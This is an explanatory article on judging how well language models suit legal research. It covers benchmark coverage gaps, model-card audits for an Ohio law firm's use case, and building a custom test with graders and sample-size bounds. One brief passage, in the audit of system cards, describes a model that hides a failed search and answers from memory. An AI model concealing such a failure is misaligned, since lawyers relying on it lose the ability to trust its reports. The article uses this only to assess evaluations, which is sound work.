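As a language model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers. The numbers are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many things. Researchers can train a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the list as a combination of patterns from a large dictionary and to rebuild the list from those patterns. The training penalizes using many patterns at once (hence "sparse"), so a pattern often corresponds to one recognizable thing, such as football or palindromes. Another language model then reads the texts in which the pattern is most active and writes a label for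 it.

Bohacek and colleagues call these patterns concepts. The dictionary they used for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has about 65,000 of them. The method then has four steps:

1. **Measure how active each concept is in each test item.** The activation s(c, i) of concept c in item i is its average over all the tokens in the item. Averaging keeps long items from counting more than short ones.
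2. **Calculate the concept's coverage in a benchmark.** If A(c) is the sum of s(c, i) over all items, and Ā is the average of A over all concepts in the dictionary, then

   coverage(c) = A(c) / Ā

   A coverage of 1 is average for that benchmark.
3. **Calculate the model's performance on the concept.** If m(i) is the model's score on item i, from 0 to 1, then

   performance(c) = Σ m(i) · s(c, i) / Σ s(c, i)

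A model's performance on a concept within one benchmark is its average score, with more weight on items in which the concept is more active. The concept's overall coverage is its average coverage across the whole suite, counting any benchmark that doesn't activate it as 0. The model's overall performance on the concept is averaged over only the benchmarks that do activate it.

Suppose a dictionary has three concepts, and their activations over a benchmark total 30 for poetry, 9 for arithmetic and 0 for case citation. The average total is 13, so coverage is 30/13 = 2.31 for poetry, 9/13 = 0.69 for arithmetic and 0 for case citation.

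Now suppose that 6 of the 9 points for arithmetic come from items the model got right. Its performance on arithmetic is 6/9, or 0.67. For case citation, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, because the benchmarks contain no items that test it. Recording this as zero would be a mistake, because zero would mean that the model had tried to cite cases and failed every time.

### Gaps in ten common benchmarks

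Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B with ten benchmarks for factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. A few concepts had very high coverage, including one for discussions of English Premier League football, but most had little.

The 314 concepts missing from the whole suite make up about 1% of the total. Many are about how an assistant should talk about itself, for example when explaining its limitations. The legal ones include "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". None of the ten benchmarks is dedicated to law, so the legal gaps aren't surprising, but it's a good sign that the method found them.

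A concept counts as missing if its overall coverage is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, so some benchmark items may still involve it. For example, a concept with a coverage of 0.06 in one benchmark and 0 in the other nine would have an overall coverage of 0.006 and count as missing.

Every benchmark except one lacked at least 30% of the concepts. Some of these gaps are harmless, since a mathematics test doesn't have to cover football. When the researchers asked another model which concepts were relevant to each of the ten benchmarks, it chose between 4.9% and 34.5% of them. Missing a relevant concept matters more. For example, AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, did not cover "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence", which most people would expect in a test of reasoning.

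The most convincing gaps come from a separate analysis of well-known benchmarks, which used a different small model, Qwen3-4B. In SWE-Bench, the bug-fixing test, compilation and computer security were among the concepts with the least coverage. None of the twelve software projects the benchmark draws on is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, the test of general knowledge, low coverage for certain pairs of concepts suggested that it had no questions on the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed this.

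Anyone can verify these gaps without a sparse autoencoder. But they are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how many of the method's other suggestions would also be confirmed.

### How stable are the results?

Bohacek and colleagues reran the Llama analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items from every benchmark. The results varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.025 for coverage and 0.014 for performance. However, this can't show whether the list of missing concepts is right, because dropping items can't add a concept the benchmarks lack.

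They also repeated the analysis with Gemma 2 2B's dictionary, which has only about 16,000 concepts. The overall distributions and the broad themes among the best and worst concepts were similar, but individual concepts often had no exact match. For example, Llama's dictionary has a concept for explaining how long something takes, and the closest one in Gemma's is for dates and sequences of numbers. The themes are therefore more trustworthy than a precise count like 314, which would change with the dictionary.

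In another check, removing the 100 items most associated with the 100 concepts on which Llama did best lowered median performance by 0.6%. Doing the same for the 100 worst concepts raised it by 1.3%. One would expect these shifts from removing items the model tends to get right or wrong, so they are only modest support for the method.

A more ambitious test started from a concept on which Qwen3-4B had scored poorly, labelled "Foreign languages, names". The researchers wrote a logic problem about two people and gave it to the model ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with them named Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly 80% of the time without names and 30% of the time with them. Testing a suspected weakness directly is the right kind of follow-up, but this test used only one problem and few runs. It also had no version with names like John and Peter, so it can't rule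 out that the model does worse with names of any kind.

### What a concept can't show

The results can't include a concept that the model doesn't represent. If a model had never learned about some specialized area of law, it might have no concept for it, and the method would report no gap. A lawyer would especially want a warning about such an area. A dictionary from another model could help, but only if that model had learned the missing concept.

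Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with the performance scores. If a concept appears mostly in hard items, the model will score badly on it even if the concept itself causes no difficulty. For example, if every question that mentions contracts also requires long division, a low score for contracts might reflect trouble with arithmetic.

For legal research, the biggest limitation is that a concept is closer to a subject than to a task. One of Llama's best-performing concepts was "Legal reasoning and argumentation patterns in multiple choice questions". A lawyer who searched the results for "legal" would find a high score. But a model can pick the right option from a list without finding a case, checking whether it is still good law or citing it, so most of the steps of legal research would still be untested.

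The method also requires the text of the test items, so outsiders couldn't run it on the private questions in Legal Research Bench, although Vals AI could run it and publish the results.

### Weak spots and missing tasks

Other tools look for gaps in a model's abilities using only the test items and the model's scores. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model describe the ability each item requires. It groups items with similar descriptions, then splits each group into smaller ones until it has a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and single items at the bottom. A language model then writes a description of each group.

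The user chooses a threshold, such as 60%, and a statistical test checks whether the model's true success rate on a group of items is likely to be below it. Getting 10 out of 20 items right is only weak evidence of this, because a model with a true rate of 60% would do that badly about a quarter of the time. If the model gets 100 out of 200 right, chance is a very unlikely explanation. With many groups, a few will still appear to fall below the threshold by luck, and the user's choice of threshold is the method's only way to correct for this.

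On the MATH benchmark, the tree showed that GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of items on counting combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those on analyzing geometry with trigonometry. Such a tree is a good way to find weak topics that an average dilutes, especially when nobody has labelled them.

A model's apparent weakness is sometimes a fault in the test. In one group of Chatbot Arena prompts, two much weaker models ranked well above GPT-4. The group contained many toxic requests, and Zeng and colleagues found that voters tended to prefer the models that complied.

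But EvalTree builds every group from items already in the benchmark. Applied to the 1,000 haiku prompts, it might show that the model does poorly on winter subjects, but it could not show that the benchmark lacks legal research, because no item would lead to that group. Competency Gaps can at least suggest that legal research may be missing, since its dictionary comes from outside the benchmark.

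### Comparing test items with what people ask

Evaluators can find missing tasks as well as missing subjects by comparing a benchmark with records of real use. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares about 6,000 climate questions that people had asked language models with about 3,000 items from ClimaQA, a climate science benchmark. A language model labelled each question and benchmark item by topic, by what the person wanted (a fact or advice, for instance) and by the form of the expected answer.

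Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points higher than its share of real users' questions, while climate policy and the energy transition were almost absent from the benchmark. The benchmark also leaned toward simple requests. About 60% of its items were requests to look up a fact, roughly 40 percentage points more than among real users' questions, which were more often requests for advice or help with writing.

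When Liu and colleagues then looked only at questions about atmospheric science, they still found the differences in what people wanted and in the form of the answer. Adding policy questions to the benchmark would therefore fix only part of the problem. A legal test could be perfectly balanced between contracts, family law and tax and still contain only quiz questions.

The study covers one subject and one benchmark, so the size of the mismatch may not carry over to law. A comparison with usage records also misses whatever those records omit, which often includes the work of law firms. A lawyer may do better to start from a description of the task itself.

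In BenchBrowser, a search tool that Diddee and colleagues built, a user types in a task and a language model writes three sample test questions for it. The tool then searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for the ones most similar to the samples, and another model removes the obviously irrelevant results. The whole search takes about five seconds.

Small changes to the task can expose large gaps in coverage. A model acting as judge rated 87% of the results for "write a function in Python" as relevant, but only 10% for the same request in Go, another programming language. Someone who chose a model for Go by its general coding score would be relying mostly on evidence about other languages.

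A low figure could also mean that the search failed to find relevant items, but the researchers saw the same trends with a simple keyword search. The judge is less reliable. On one set of tasks, it rated the results' relevance at 0.88 out of 1 on average, while people rated it at 0.58, so the user has to read the items. A lawyer who searched for "check whether a case is still good law" might get back a page of LegalBench's overruling questions. These would look highly relevant, but answering them requires no search of later decisions.

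## Checking a model card against a particular use

A grid of tasks can have hundreds of blank cells, but most won't matter to any one reader. Someone who wants a model for one kind of question can look up only the results relevant to that kind of question.

### Writing down the use

The description should fit in one sentence and state who asks, what kind of question, which jurisdiction, which tools the model has, and who checks the answer. For example:

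> An associate at a small Ohio law firm asks a model with web search whether Ohio courts would enforce a client's non-compete clause, and a partner reads every cited case before the firm gives advice.

(A non-compete clause stops an employee from leaving to work for a competitor.)

Changing any part of the sentence changes the evidence the reader needs. Without web search, the model would have to rely on its training for Ohio cases. If a worker with no lawyer were asking, nobody might notice a wrong answer until the worker had quit and been sued. If the question covered all 50 states, it would be a survey, and AI products' scores fell 11 points on multi-state questions in Vals AI's 2025 study. Describing the use only as "legal research" is too vague, because any score with "legal" in its name would seem to apply.

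The next step is to list what must be true of an answer for this use to work:

1. Every cited case exists.
2. Each case supports the sentence that cites it.
3. The answer applies Ohio law.
4. The answer includes the controlling statute or case.
5. The answer flags any case that a later decision has overruled.
6. If the search fails, the model says so.

Each claim should be specific enough that one bad answer could show it to be false. "The model is good at law" isn't.

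It also helps to ask whether the person checking the answer would notice a failure. The Ohio partner will discover an invented case when trying to open it, and will probably notice if a real case doesn't support the answer. But reading the cited cases won't reveal that the answer left out a controlling case, or that a higher court later overruled one of those cited. The firm therefore needs better evidence about missing and overruled cases than about invented ones.

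For each claim, the reader then finds the nearest published result and marks the claim as tested directly, tested by a proxy, or untested. A direct test covers the same task under similar conditions. A proxy measures something related, such as general factual accuracy.

Some tests combine several requirements into one score. Legal Research Bench, for example, passes an answer only if it contains every required point and has no invalid links. If a model passes 55% of the questions, at least 55% of its answers had no invalid links, but the true figure could be as high as 100%. An all-pass score is therefore a minimum for each requirement, and it may greatly understate how well the model meets the one a reader cares about.

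### Finding the results

*What's documented in AI?* found that more than half of the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had no model card in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 32,111 cards that existed, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 15.4% had one on evaluation and 17.4% had one on limitations. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 47% had a section on evaluation and 39% had one on limitations. About 8% of the cards with a section on uses discussed improper or out-of-scope uses.

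The researchers also ran an experiment in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, and compared their weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately after the new cards appeared. The models hadn't changed, so documentation may attract users whether or not a model suits their purpose.

These numbers describe a time when most cards were a few hundred words long. Readers of frontier system cards now face too much text instead of too little. The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 has 319 pages, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026). The practical approach is to search the card for words like "legal", "citation" and "hallucination", then read those sections in full.

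A legal score may also appear outside the model card. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a safety overview, biological, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and safeguards. But OpenAI gave a result on a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, when it announced the models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Conversely, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 14 benchmarks, none of them legal, although Anthropic's system cards for earlier models include Harvey's legal benchmark. A reader should check both the card and the launch material before marking a use as untested.

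### What to check in a proxy

Most of the results a reader finds will be proxies. Their value depends on the details of the test, starting with the content of its questions. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a published score of 59.3% on a test covering 55 professional subdomains, some of them legal. If law were one of 55 equal parts, the model would get the same overall score whether it failed every legal question and averaged 60.4% on the rest, or passed every legal question and averaged 58.5% on the rest.

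The next thing to check is whether the model could search the internet during the test. Vals AI runs Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark with internet access disabled, so a good score there is little help to an associate who needs the model to find Ohio cases.

The model tested may not be the one offered to users. For three of the benchmarks in Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2, the only result in that model's column is from Claude Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards. The table labels these results, but a hurried reader could easily miss the labels. Small changes in version number can matter too. On Vals AI's run of the legal benchmark, GPT-6 Astra completed 7.08% of the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released 11 weeks later, completed 16.25%.

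Settings also affect scores. Most developers let users choose a model's effort level, which controls how much it reasons before answering. Anthropic's table uses the highest level available unless otherwise noted, while a lawyer may be using the default. More effort isn't always better. Two days after publishing its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected it, reporting that the model did best on one benchmark, Vending-Bench, at "high effort" rather than "max effort".

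The date of a test matters partly because developers revise their results. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI changed the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the original runs. The company also warns that readers generally shouldn't compare safety scores across its cards, because the policies, datasets and graders change. In subjects like law, the correct answers can change too. If Ohio changed its rules on non-compete clauses next month, the correct answer would be wrong according to a test written this month.

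Which model ranks higher can depend on how a test is graded. Anthropic's table gives each model two scores on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. One is based on a rubric, and the other is an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 on the rubric, 66.1% to 61.2%, but Opus has the higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785.

A weighted score can also hide a difference that matters to a particular user. In its study of legal research products, Vals AI (2025) gave accuracy 50% of the weight and source quality 40%. Suppose one product scores 90% for accuracy and 60% for sources, while another scores 70% and 85%. Both get 69 points from these two parts. The Ohio partner, who reads the sources anyway, might prefer the product with better sources, but a worker who will read only the answer needs the more accurate one.

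Graders can also have technical faults. Some tasks in Harvey's benchmark ask for a redline, a document that shows what the drafter added and deleted. Vals AI found that the software dropped these tracked changes when it read the files, so the judge models didn't receive the edits they were supposed to grade. Vals AI fixed the bug, which few readers would have discovered from a score.

Finally, the reader should look for results split by subgroup and check how many test items each result is based on. Vals AI reports the legal benchmark by area of practice. Averaged over all models, the completion rate was highest in energy and natural resources, at 30.5%. But the benchmark has only 120 tasks across 24 practice areas, an average of five per area. A split by state, which the Ohio firm would want, would leave even fewer tasks in each group.

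### A model and the products built on it

Developers usually test a model on its own, but lawyers use it as part of a product that adds instructions, search tools, databases, safeguards and default settings. The product may therefore perform better or worse than the model's score suggests.

OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes a product of this kind, made of GPT-6 Astra plus settings, tools and context for legal work. As Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, explains, the model itself is the same. OpenAI added instructions for legal analysis and an index of US case law, statutes, regulations and other sources. It then compared the product with the plain model on 200 private questions from Legal Research Bench, with both at their highest effort level. Vals AI's own result for Claude Fable 5.1 on the benchmark's leaderboard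 is included here for comparison:

| System | Who published the result | Search tools | Questions | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Web search | 200 | 38.7% |
| Astra for Law | OpenAI | Legal index | 200 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Vals AI | Web search and a US case-law database | 208 | 55.29% |

The product's pass rate was 15.3 percentage points higher than that of the model with web search. Even if we treat the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the margin of error on that gap is about 10 points, so the gain is probably real but could be small. OpenAI sells the product and chose the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gain.

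Riley also reports that Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases on case-law questions than the plain model did. This is a relative gain, so its practical meaning depends on how many cases the plain model found. If the plain model had found 50 out of 100 cases, the product would have found 62 and still missed 38.

Among the plain models, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.29%, but Claude had a case-law database and GPT-6 Astra didn't. The gap almost disappeared when GPT-6 Astra had a legal index. The questions also differed, so the table doesn't show which model is better at legal research.

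A product can also do worse than the model in the card. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and most Claude applications automatically send a question flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Questions flagged by the biology safeguards go to Claude Opus 5. If the main model succeeds at a rate a, the fallback model succeeds at a rate b, and a share f of the questions go to the fallback, then

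product success rate = (1 − f)a + fb

Suppose the main model's success rate, a, is 55% and the fallback model's, b, is 40%. If 2% of a firm's questions go to the fallback model, the overall success rate falls to 54.7%, a drop too small to notice. A firm that defends people accused of hacking might have 60% of its questions flagged and sent to the fallback model, and its success rate would be 46%. These figures are invented, but a fallback model did answer some of the Legal Research Bench questions for Claude Fable 5.1.

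Evaluators treat fallbacks differently. Vals AI counted the fallback model's answers in the main score. According to Newsroom America, citing OpenAI's announcement, the leaderboard results for Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. A reader who expects fallbacks in practice would want those tasks included.

OpenAI runs its safety tests on the model without the system-level safeguards in its products, so the results may overstate how often those products give harmful answers.

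Less visible software can matter too. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, describes a test setup that keeps the model's reasoning between requests so that it can reuse earlier work. A product that discards this reasoning might do worse on long tasks. Connections to outside data also vary. Thomson Reuters offers one that gives Claude access to primary law in Westlaw (Fortune, 2026), so two lawyers who both use Claude may have very different research tools.

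There is no standard way to estimate a product's score from the score of the model it uses. In the 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues, the specialized legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but in Vals AI's study the following year, ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal products. How much the added software helps depends on the software and on what the model can already do, so the safest evidence is a test of the product itself.

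### Auditing two system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 within two days of each other in September 2026. Both companies have since released successors, but these two models have published scores on Legal Research Bench.

The table below compares the Ohio firm's six claims with those results. For OpenAI's card, it lists the closest test under its exact heading. For Anthropic's card, it uses the legal test, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which supplies client files but no case-law search.

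| Claim | Closest heading in the GPT-6 Astra card | Legal Agent Benchmark, in the Claude Fable 5.1 card | Legal Research Bench, outside both cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cited case exists | Proxy: "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users" | Untested | Direct: an invalid link fails the answer |
| Each case supports the sentence citing it | Proxy: "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users" | Proxy: accurate use of the client's files | Proxy: required points and valid links |
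| The answer applies Ohio law | Untested | Untested | Proxy: questions on US law, with no Ohio score |
| The answer includes the controlling authority | Untested | Untested | Direct, where it is a required point |
| The answer flags overruled cases | Untested | Untested | Direct, on questions about whether a rule is still in force |
| The model says if the search fails | Proxy: "Broken Search Tool" | Untested | Untested: admitting failure earns no credit |

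None of the headings in OpenAI's card mentions law. The section on hallucinations includes "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", which presumably uses conversations in which people reported a factual error. The error rate there should therefore be higher than in ordinary use, and few of the errors are likely to involve Ohio case law. "Broken Search Tool", one of two tests under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users", is a better proxy for legal research than its name may suggest. A model that hides a failed search and answers from memory is dangerous in any subject, and it would probably do the same in legal research.

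Anthropic's card does include a legal test, but the test covers little of what the Ohio firm needs. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 as an advance in "coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving", but a model can do excellent knowledge work with the documents it receives and still miss an Ohio decision that the firm needs.

The most useful number for the firm is therefore GPT-6 Astra's 38.7%, which is in neither card. It comes from a test in which the model had only web search, as it would when the associate uses it. More than six in ten of its answers failed at least one requirement, although many may still have contained the right cases. Claude Fable 5.1's 55.29% is less applicable because the associate doesn't have a case-law database. Both scores are for the whole US, so even the entries marked "direct" are only proxies for Ohio.

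The companies' launch material adds less than it seems to. The legal evidence in OpenAI's post on GPT-6 Astra includes praise from Harvey's head of applied research, who called the model "a significant quality improvement over GPT‑5.6 Sol across complex legal tasks". This is a fair reason to try the model, but the comment doesn't give an error rate, and it comes from a customer that builds products on OpenAI's models.

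OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026), published with GPT-6.2, reports that the updated product came first on Harvey LAB-AA and was "a top performer" on Legal Research Bench and a test of brief writing. "A top performer" could mean second or fifth. First place on LAB-AA is more impressive, but GPT-6.2 Astra came 12th out of 44 in Vals AI's run of Harvey's benchmark. The two rankings don't contradict each other, because Vals AI tested the model without the legal product around it and says its results aren't comparable with LAB-AA.

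Claude has a similar pair of results. Harvey (2026) announced in June that Claude Fable 5 had completed 13.3% of the tasks on its Legal Agent Benchmark, a record at the time. In November, Vals AI reported 5.00% for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. The lower score is more likely due to differences in the tasks and the software than to two rounds of improvements making the model that much worse at legal work. A firm therefore can't tell from these two numbers whether to upgrade.

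### Reject, test, restrict or accept with checking

The firm can still consider using the model even if many entries in the audit are marked "untested" or "proxy". Lawyers were right only 71% of the time in Vals AI's 2025 study, and new associates don't come with published test results either. The firm has four options, and the choice depends mostly on how serious a failure would be and who would catch it.

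Rejecting the model makes sense if a direct test shows that it fails too often on something the checker can't catch. It also makes sense if nobody will check the answers and a mistake would be serious, as when a worker with no lawyer is deciding whether to quit. Sometimes a firm can reject a model without looking at any scores. For example, Anthropic's Fable models require 30 days of data retention by default. Eligible customers can get an exemption, but a firm without one would have to reject these models if its client forbids any retention.

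Testing is the best choice when an important claim is untested or has been tested only by proxy, and the firm expects to ask the same kind of question often. Fifty trial questions are a lot of work for one non-compete clause, but worthwhile for a firm that handles three a week.

A firm can restrict the use when the evidence supports only part of it. The Ohio associate could ask the model for a list of relevant cases, then use a conventional citator to check whether they are still good law. The firm can also restrict use by subject if the published results show that the model does much better in some areas of law than in others.

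Accepting with checking is justified when checking costs less than the model saves. Suppose the research takes r minutes by hand, checking an answer takes c minutes, and a share p of the answers are good enough to use. If the lawyer has to start from scratch whenever an answer fails, the average time with the model is c + (1 − p)r. This is less than r only if

c < pr

For research that takes an hour by hand, a model with a 38.7% success rate saves time if checking takes less than about 23 minutes. At 54%, the limit is about 32 minutes. These limits are somewhat too strict, because a failed answer that includes the right main cases still saves the lawyer some work.

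The formula also depends on the checker catching every failure, which takes much less time for some claims than for others. Looking up whether a case exists takes seconds. Free Law Project offers free tools that check an AI's work against real court records, including a plugin for ChatGPT Enterprise. But to be sure an answer hasn't left out a controlling case, the lawyer has to search for one, which can take nearly as long as doing the research by hand.

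The check also has to be independent of the model's source. Astra for Law gets its case law from CourtListener, Free Law Project's database. Checking its citations there would still expose an invented case, but if a recent Ohio decision were missing from CourtListener, both the product and the check would miss it.

The evidence supports letting the Ohio firm's associate use either model to find candidate cases and draft an outline, as long as someone runs every case through a citator and searches separately for controlling Ohio authority. Even if that search regularly turns up nothing new, the firm should test the model on Ohio questions before dropping it, because no published result shows how often either model misses an Ohio case.

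## Building a test for a use the published scores leave out

The Ohio firm can find out how often a model misses an Ohio case by writing its own questions. Suppose it wants to use the model for all its employment research, not just non-compete clauses. It has to choose the questions, work out the right answers, grade the model's responses and decide what result is good enough.

### Choosing the questions

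The population, or the full set of questions the test should represent, is every employment-law question the firm's associates would ask the model over the next year. Nobody can list those in advance, so the firm needs a stand-in. Harvey built BigLaw Bench from time entries, the short descriptions of work that lawyers write for their bills. Harvey's team reasoned that lawyers bill all their work, so a full set of entries closely reflects what they do. The Ohio firm could draw at random from the research entries in last year's bills. Bills leave out questions that weren't worth an hour of a lawyer's time, and associates may well ask a model those questions, so it would also help to have associates log their questions for a month.

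People who pick questions by hand tend to choose interesting ones or ones the model is known to get wrong. To guard against this, Magesh and colleagues registered their questions publicly before running any of the tools. A firm can get most of the benefit by finalizing its list before anyone tries the model on it. It should also keep the associates' wording, including the vague parts, and change only the facts that identify a client.

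A plain random sample might contain only two or three questions about a statute that changed last month, though these could be the ones the model gets wrong. The firm should divide the population into strata and draw a set number of questions from each. It could divide by jurisdiction, field of law, question type and how recently the law changed, but three jurisdictions, four fields, four question types and two ages of law make 96 combinations, far too many to test. It's better to keep only the divisions where the model's success rate, or the harm from a mistake, is likely to differ.

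The Ohio firm is testing one field, so it doesn't have to divide by field. Six strata might be enough:

| Stratum | Example |
|---|---|
| Settled Ohio law | Will a court enforce a two-year non-compete against a sales manager? |
| Recently changed law | A question that depends on a statute or decision less than two years old |
| Conflicting authorities | A question on which Ohio's appeals courts disagree |
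| Federal law or another state's law | An employee who signed in Ohio now works from Michigan |
| False premise | The associate wrongly believes that a court has overruled a case |
| No authority on point | A situation that no Ohio court has ruled on |

Each question should go in exactly one stratum, or the firm can't reweight the results later. Questions in Legal Research Bench, the set of attorney-written questions that Vals AI runs, can have several labels, and 37.8% of them involve more than one area of law. Overlapping labels are fine for describing results, but their shares add up to more than 100%, so the firm can't use them as weights.

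People ask questions with false premises. Magesh and colleagues included 22 of them in their 202 questions, alongside 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular place or time and 30 about simple facts. In one, they asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels. They also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and it offered a real case in which a different judge had written the opinion.

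The tested tools were more accurate on questions with false premises than on the questions lawyers ask most. A firm that includes many false-premise questions in its average could therefore make a tool look better than it is, so it should report the scores on those questions separately.

Questions with no authority on point are harder to write because someone has to establish that nothing exists, so two lawyers should search independently. A correct answer includes a statement that no Ohio court has decided the question, the closest cases, and an honest explanation of how they differ. Published tests may contain few such questions, since benchmark developers prefer questions with an objective answer. The firm also can't assume that telling the model to acknowledge uncertainty will fix its citations. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), such instructions reduced some confident fabrication but didn't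 make the citations more correct.

A model could pass this group of questions by always replying that there is no authority. The firm can catch this by pairing each question with a similar one that an Ohio court has decided.

### Writing the answer key and dating it

Legal Research Bench is a good model for the answer key. Drozdov and colleagues had practicing attorneys write each question, a full answer, a list of sources and a set of pass-or-fail criteria. These attorneys had to judge that each criterion was necessary for a correct answer and that the full set was sufficient. At least one other attorney then reviewed the item. Fifteen attorneys with an average of 15 years' experience did the work without AI help beyond light copyediting, and each item took about four attorney-hours.

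Where the law might change, the question includes the words "Answer as of" and a date. This keeps the answer key valid, which is useful for a benchmark that will run for years. But the firm's associates need current law, and if a court overruled the main case after the date in the question, the model would have to ignore that decision to pass. For the questions on recently changed law, the firm should put the date on the key instead of in the question, and recheck the key just before each run.

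Keys also contain plain mistakes, even in tests built by professionals. Vals AI reports that Harvey had to replace a source document in the private part of the Legal Agent Benchmark because it didn't match its task. When several good models give the same answer and it differs from the key, a lawyer should recheck the key. The key should also list acceptable alternatives, since three different cases may support a point equally well.

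### Lawyers and models as graders

Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand. Three people did the first grading, and a fourth regraded 48 answers spread across the tools and question types. The fourth grader used only the written instructions, without seeing the earlier grades or discussing the answers. The two sets of grades agreed 85.4% of the time. Graders who discuss hard cases would probably agree more often, but their agreement wouldn't show whether the instructions were clear.

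Agreement can be high by chance, which is why researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the graders agreed and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers. If they did so at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Actual agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.17, compared with the 0.77 that Magesh and colleagues got.

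A language model is a much cheaper grader. Drozdov and colleagues had three attorneys and three models grade the same 341 criteria, taken from 45 answers. GPT-5.4, the judge they chose, matched the attorneys' majority 87.4% of the time. The paper's figure for the attorneys is lower, at 83.4%, but its table of results describes that figure as agreement between pairs of attorneys. With three people giving pass-or-fail grades, 83.4% agreement between pairs means that the average attorney matched the majority 91.7% of the time, although each attorney's own vote counts toward that majority. On whole answers, the judge did slightly worse than the attorneys (86.7% against 87.9%). It still looks like a usable grader, but these results don't show that it grades better than a lawyer.

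The direction of a grader's errors matters too. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with the majority exactly as often as GPT-5.4, but it wrongly failed 9.7% of the criteria and wrongly passed 2.9%, while GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 7.0% and wrongly passed 5.6%. Drozdov and colleagues preferred GPT-5.4, whose errors were more balanced, because they wanted accurate overall scores. A firm deciding whether a tool is safe might prefer Gemini, the stricter grader.

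Model graders also have to classify differences as minor or serious. Thomson Reuters (2024) gives an example in which the attorney's short answer was "Yes, with 30 days' prior written notice" and the tool's was "Yes, with notice". The grading model rated the omission as minor because the tool gave the 30 days elsewhere in its answer. That is reasonable if the lawyer reads the whole answer, but not if the client gets only the short one. The firm can avoid leaving this to the grader by specifying in the criterion where the 30 days must appear.

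Graders can also pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each against criteria. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods, using 51 lawyers and 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench. The researchers prompted one model to write answers at three levels of quality. A lawyer scored answers against expert criteria for some tasks and picked the better of two answers for others. For each task, the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the intended one. The average correlation was 0.908 for picking the better answer and 0.150 for the criteria. Picking was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7.

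This result looks very bad for criteria, but it needs a large qualification because the better answers tended to be longer. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed which answer was longer, and they estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answers. This isn't necessarily bias, because longer legal writing may also tend to be better. The levels also differed in qualities such as depth and nuance, which a list of required points may not capture. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties.

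The Ohio firm mostly wants to know whether the cited cases are real and whether the answer includes the controlling one. It can't learn that from a side-by-side comparison, since the better of two answers may still cite an invented case. The firm should score each answer against criteria for correctness and citations, and add a blind comparison only if it is choosing between two products that both pass.

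Two lawyers can separately grade the same 50 or so answers, spread over all six strata. If they agree well, a model can grade those answers too, and if its grades agree with the lawyers', it can grade the rest. A person or a lookup in a case database should still check every citation, because a grader using only the answer key can't tell whether a case outside the key exists.

### How many questions

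Suppose the model answers 59 questions without inventing a single citation. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If it failed on a share p of such questions, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent questions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 59 questions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. To lower it to 1%, the firm would need 299 questions with no failures. (With no failures in n questions, the bound is approximately 3/n.) One invented citation in 59 questions would raise the bound to about 7.8%, and the firm would need 93 questions with only one failure to get back to 5%.

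A model that invents a citation on 1% of questions has a 45% chance of inventing at least one in a 59-question test, so a firm that rejects any tool after a single failure will reject some good ones.

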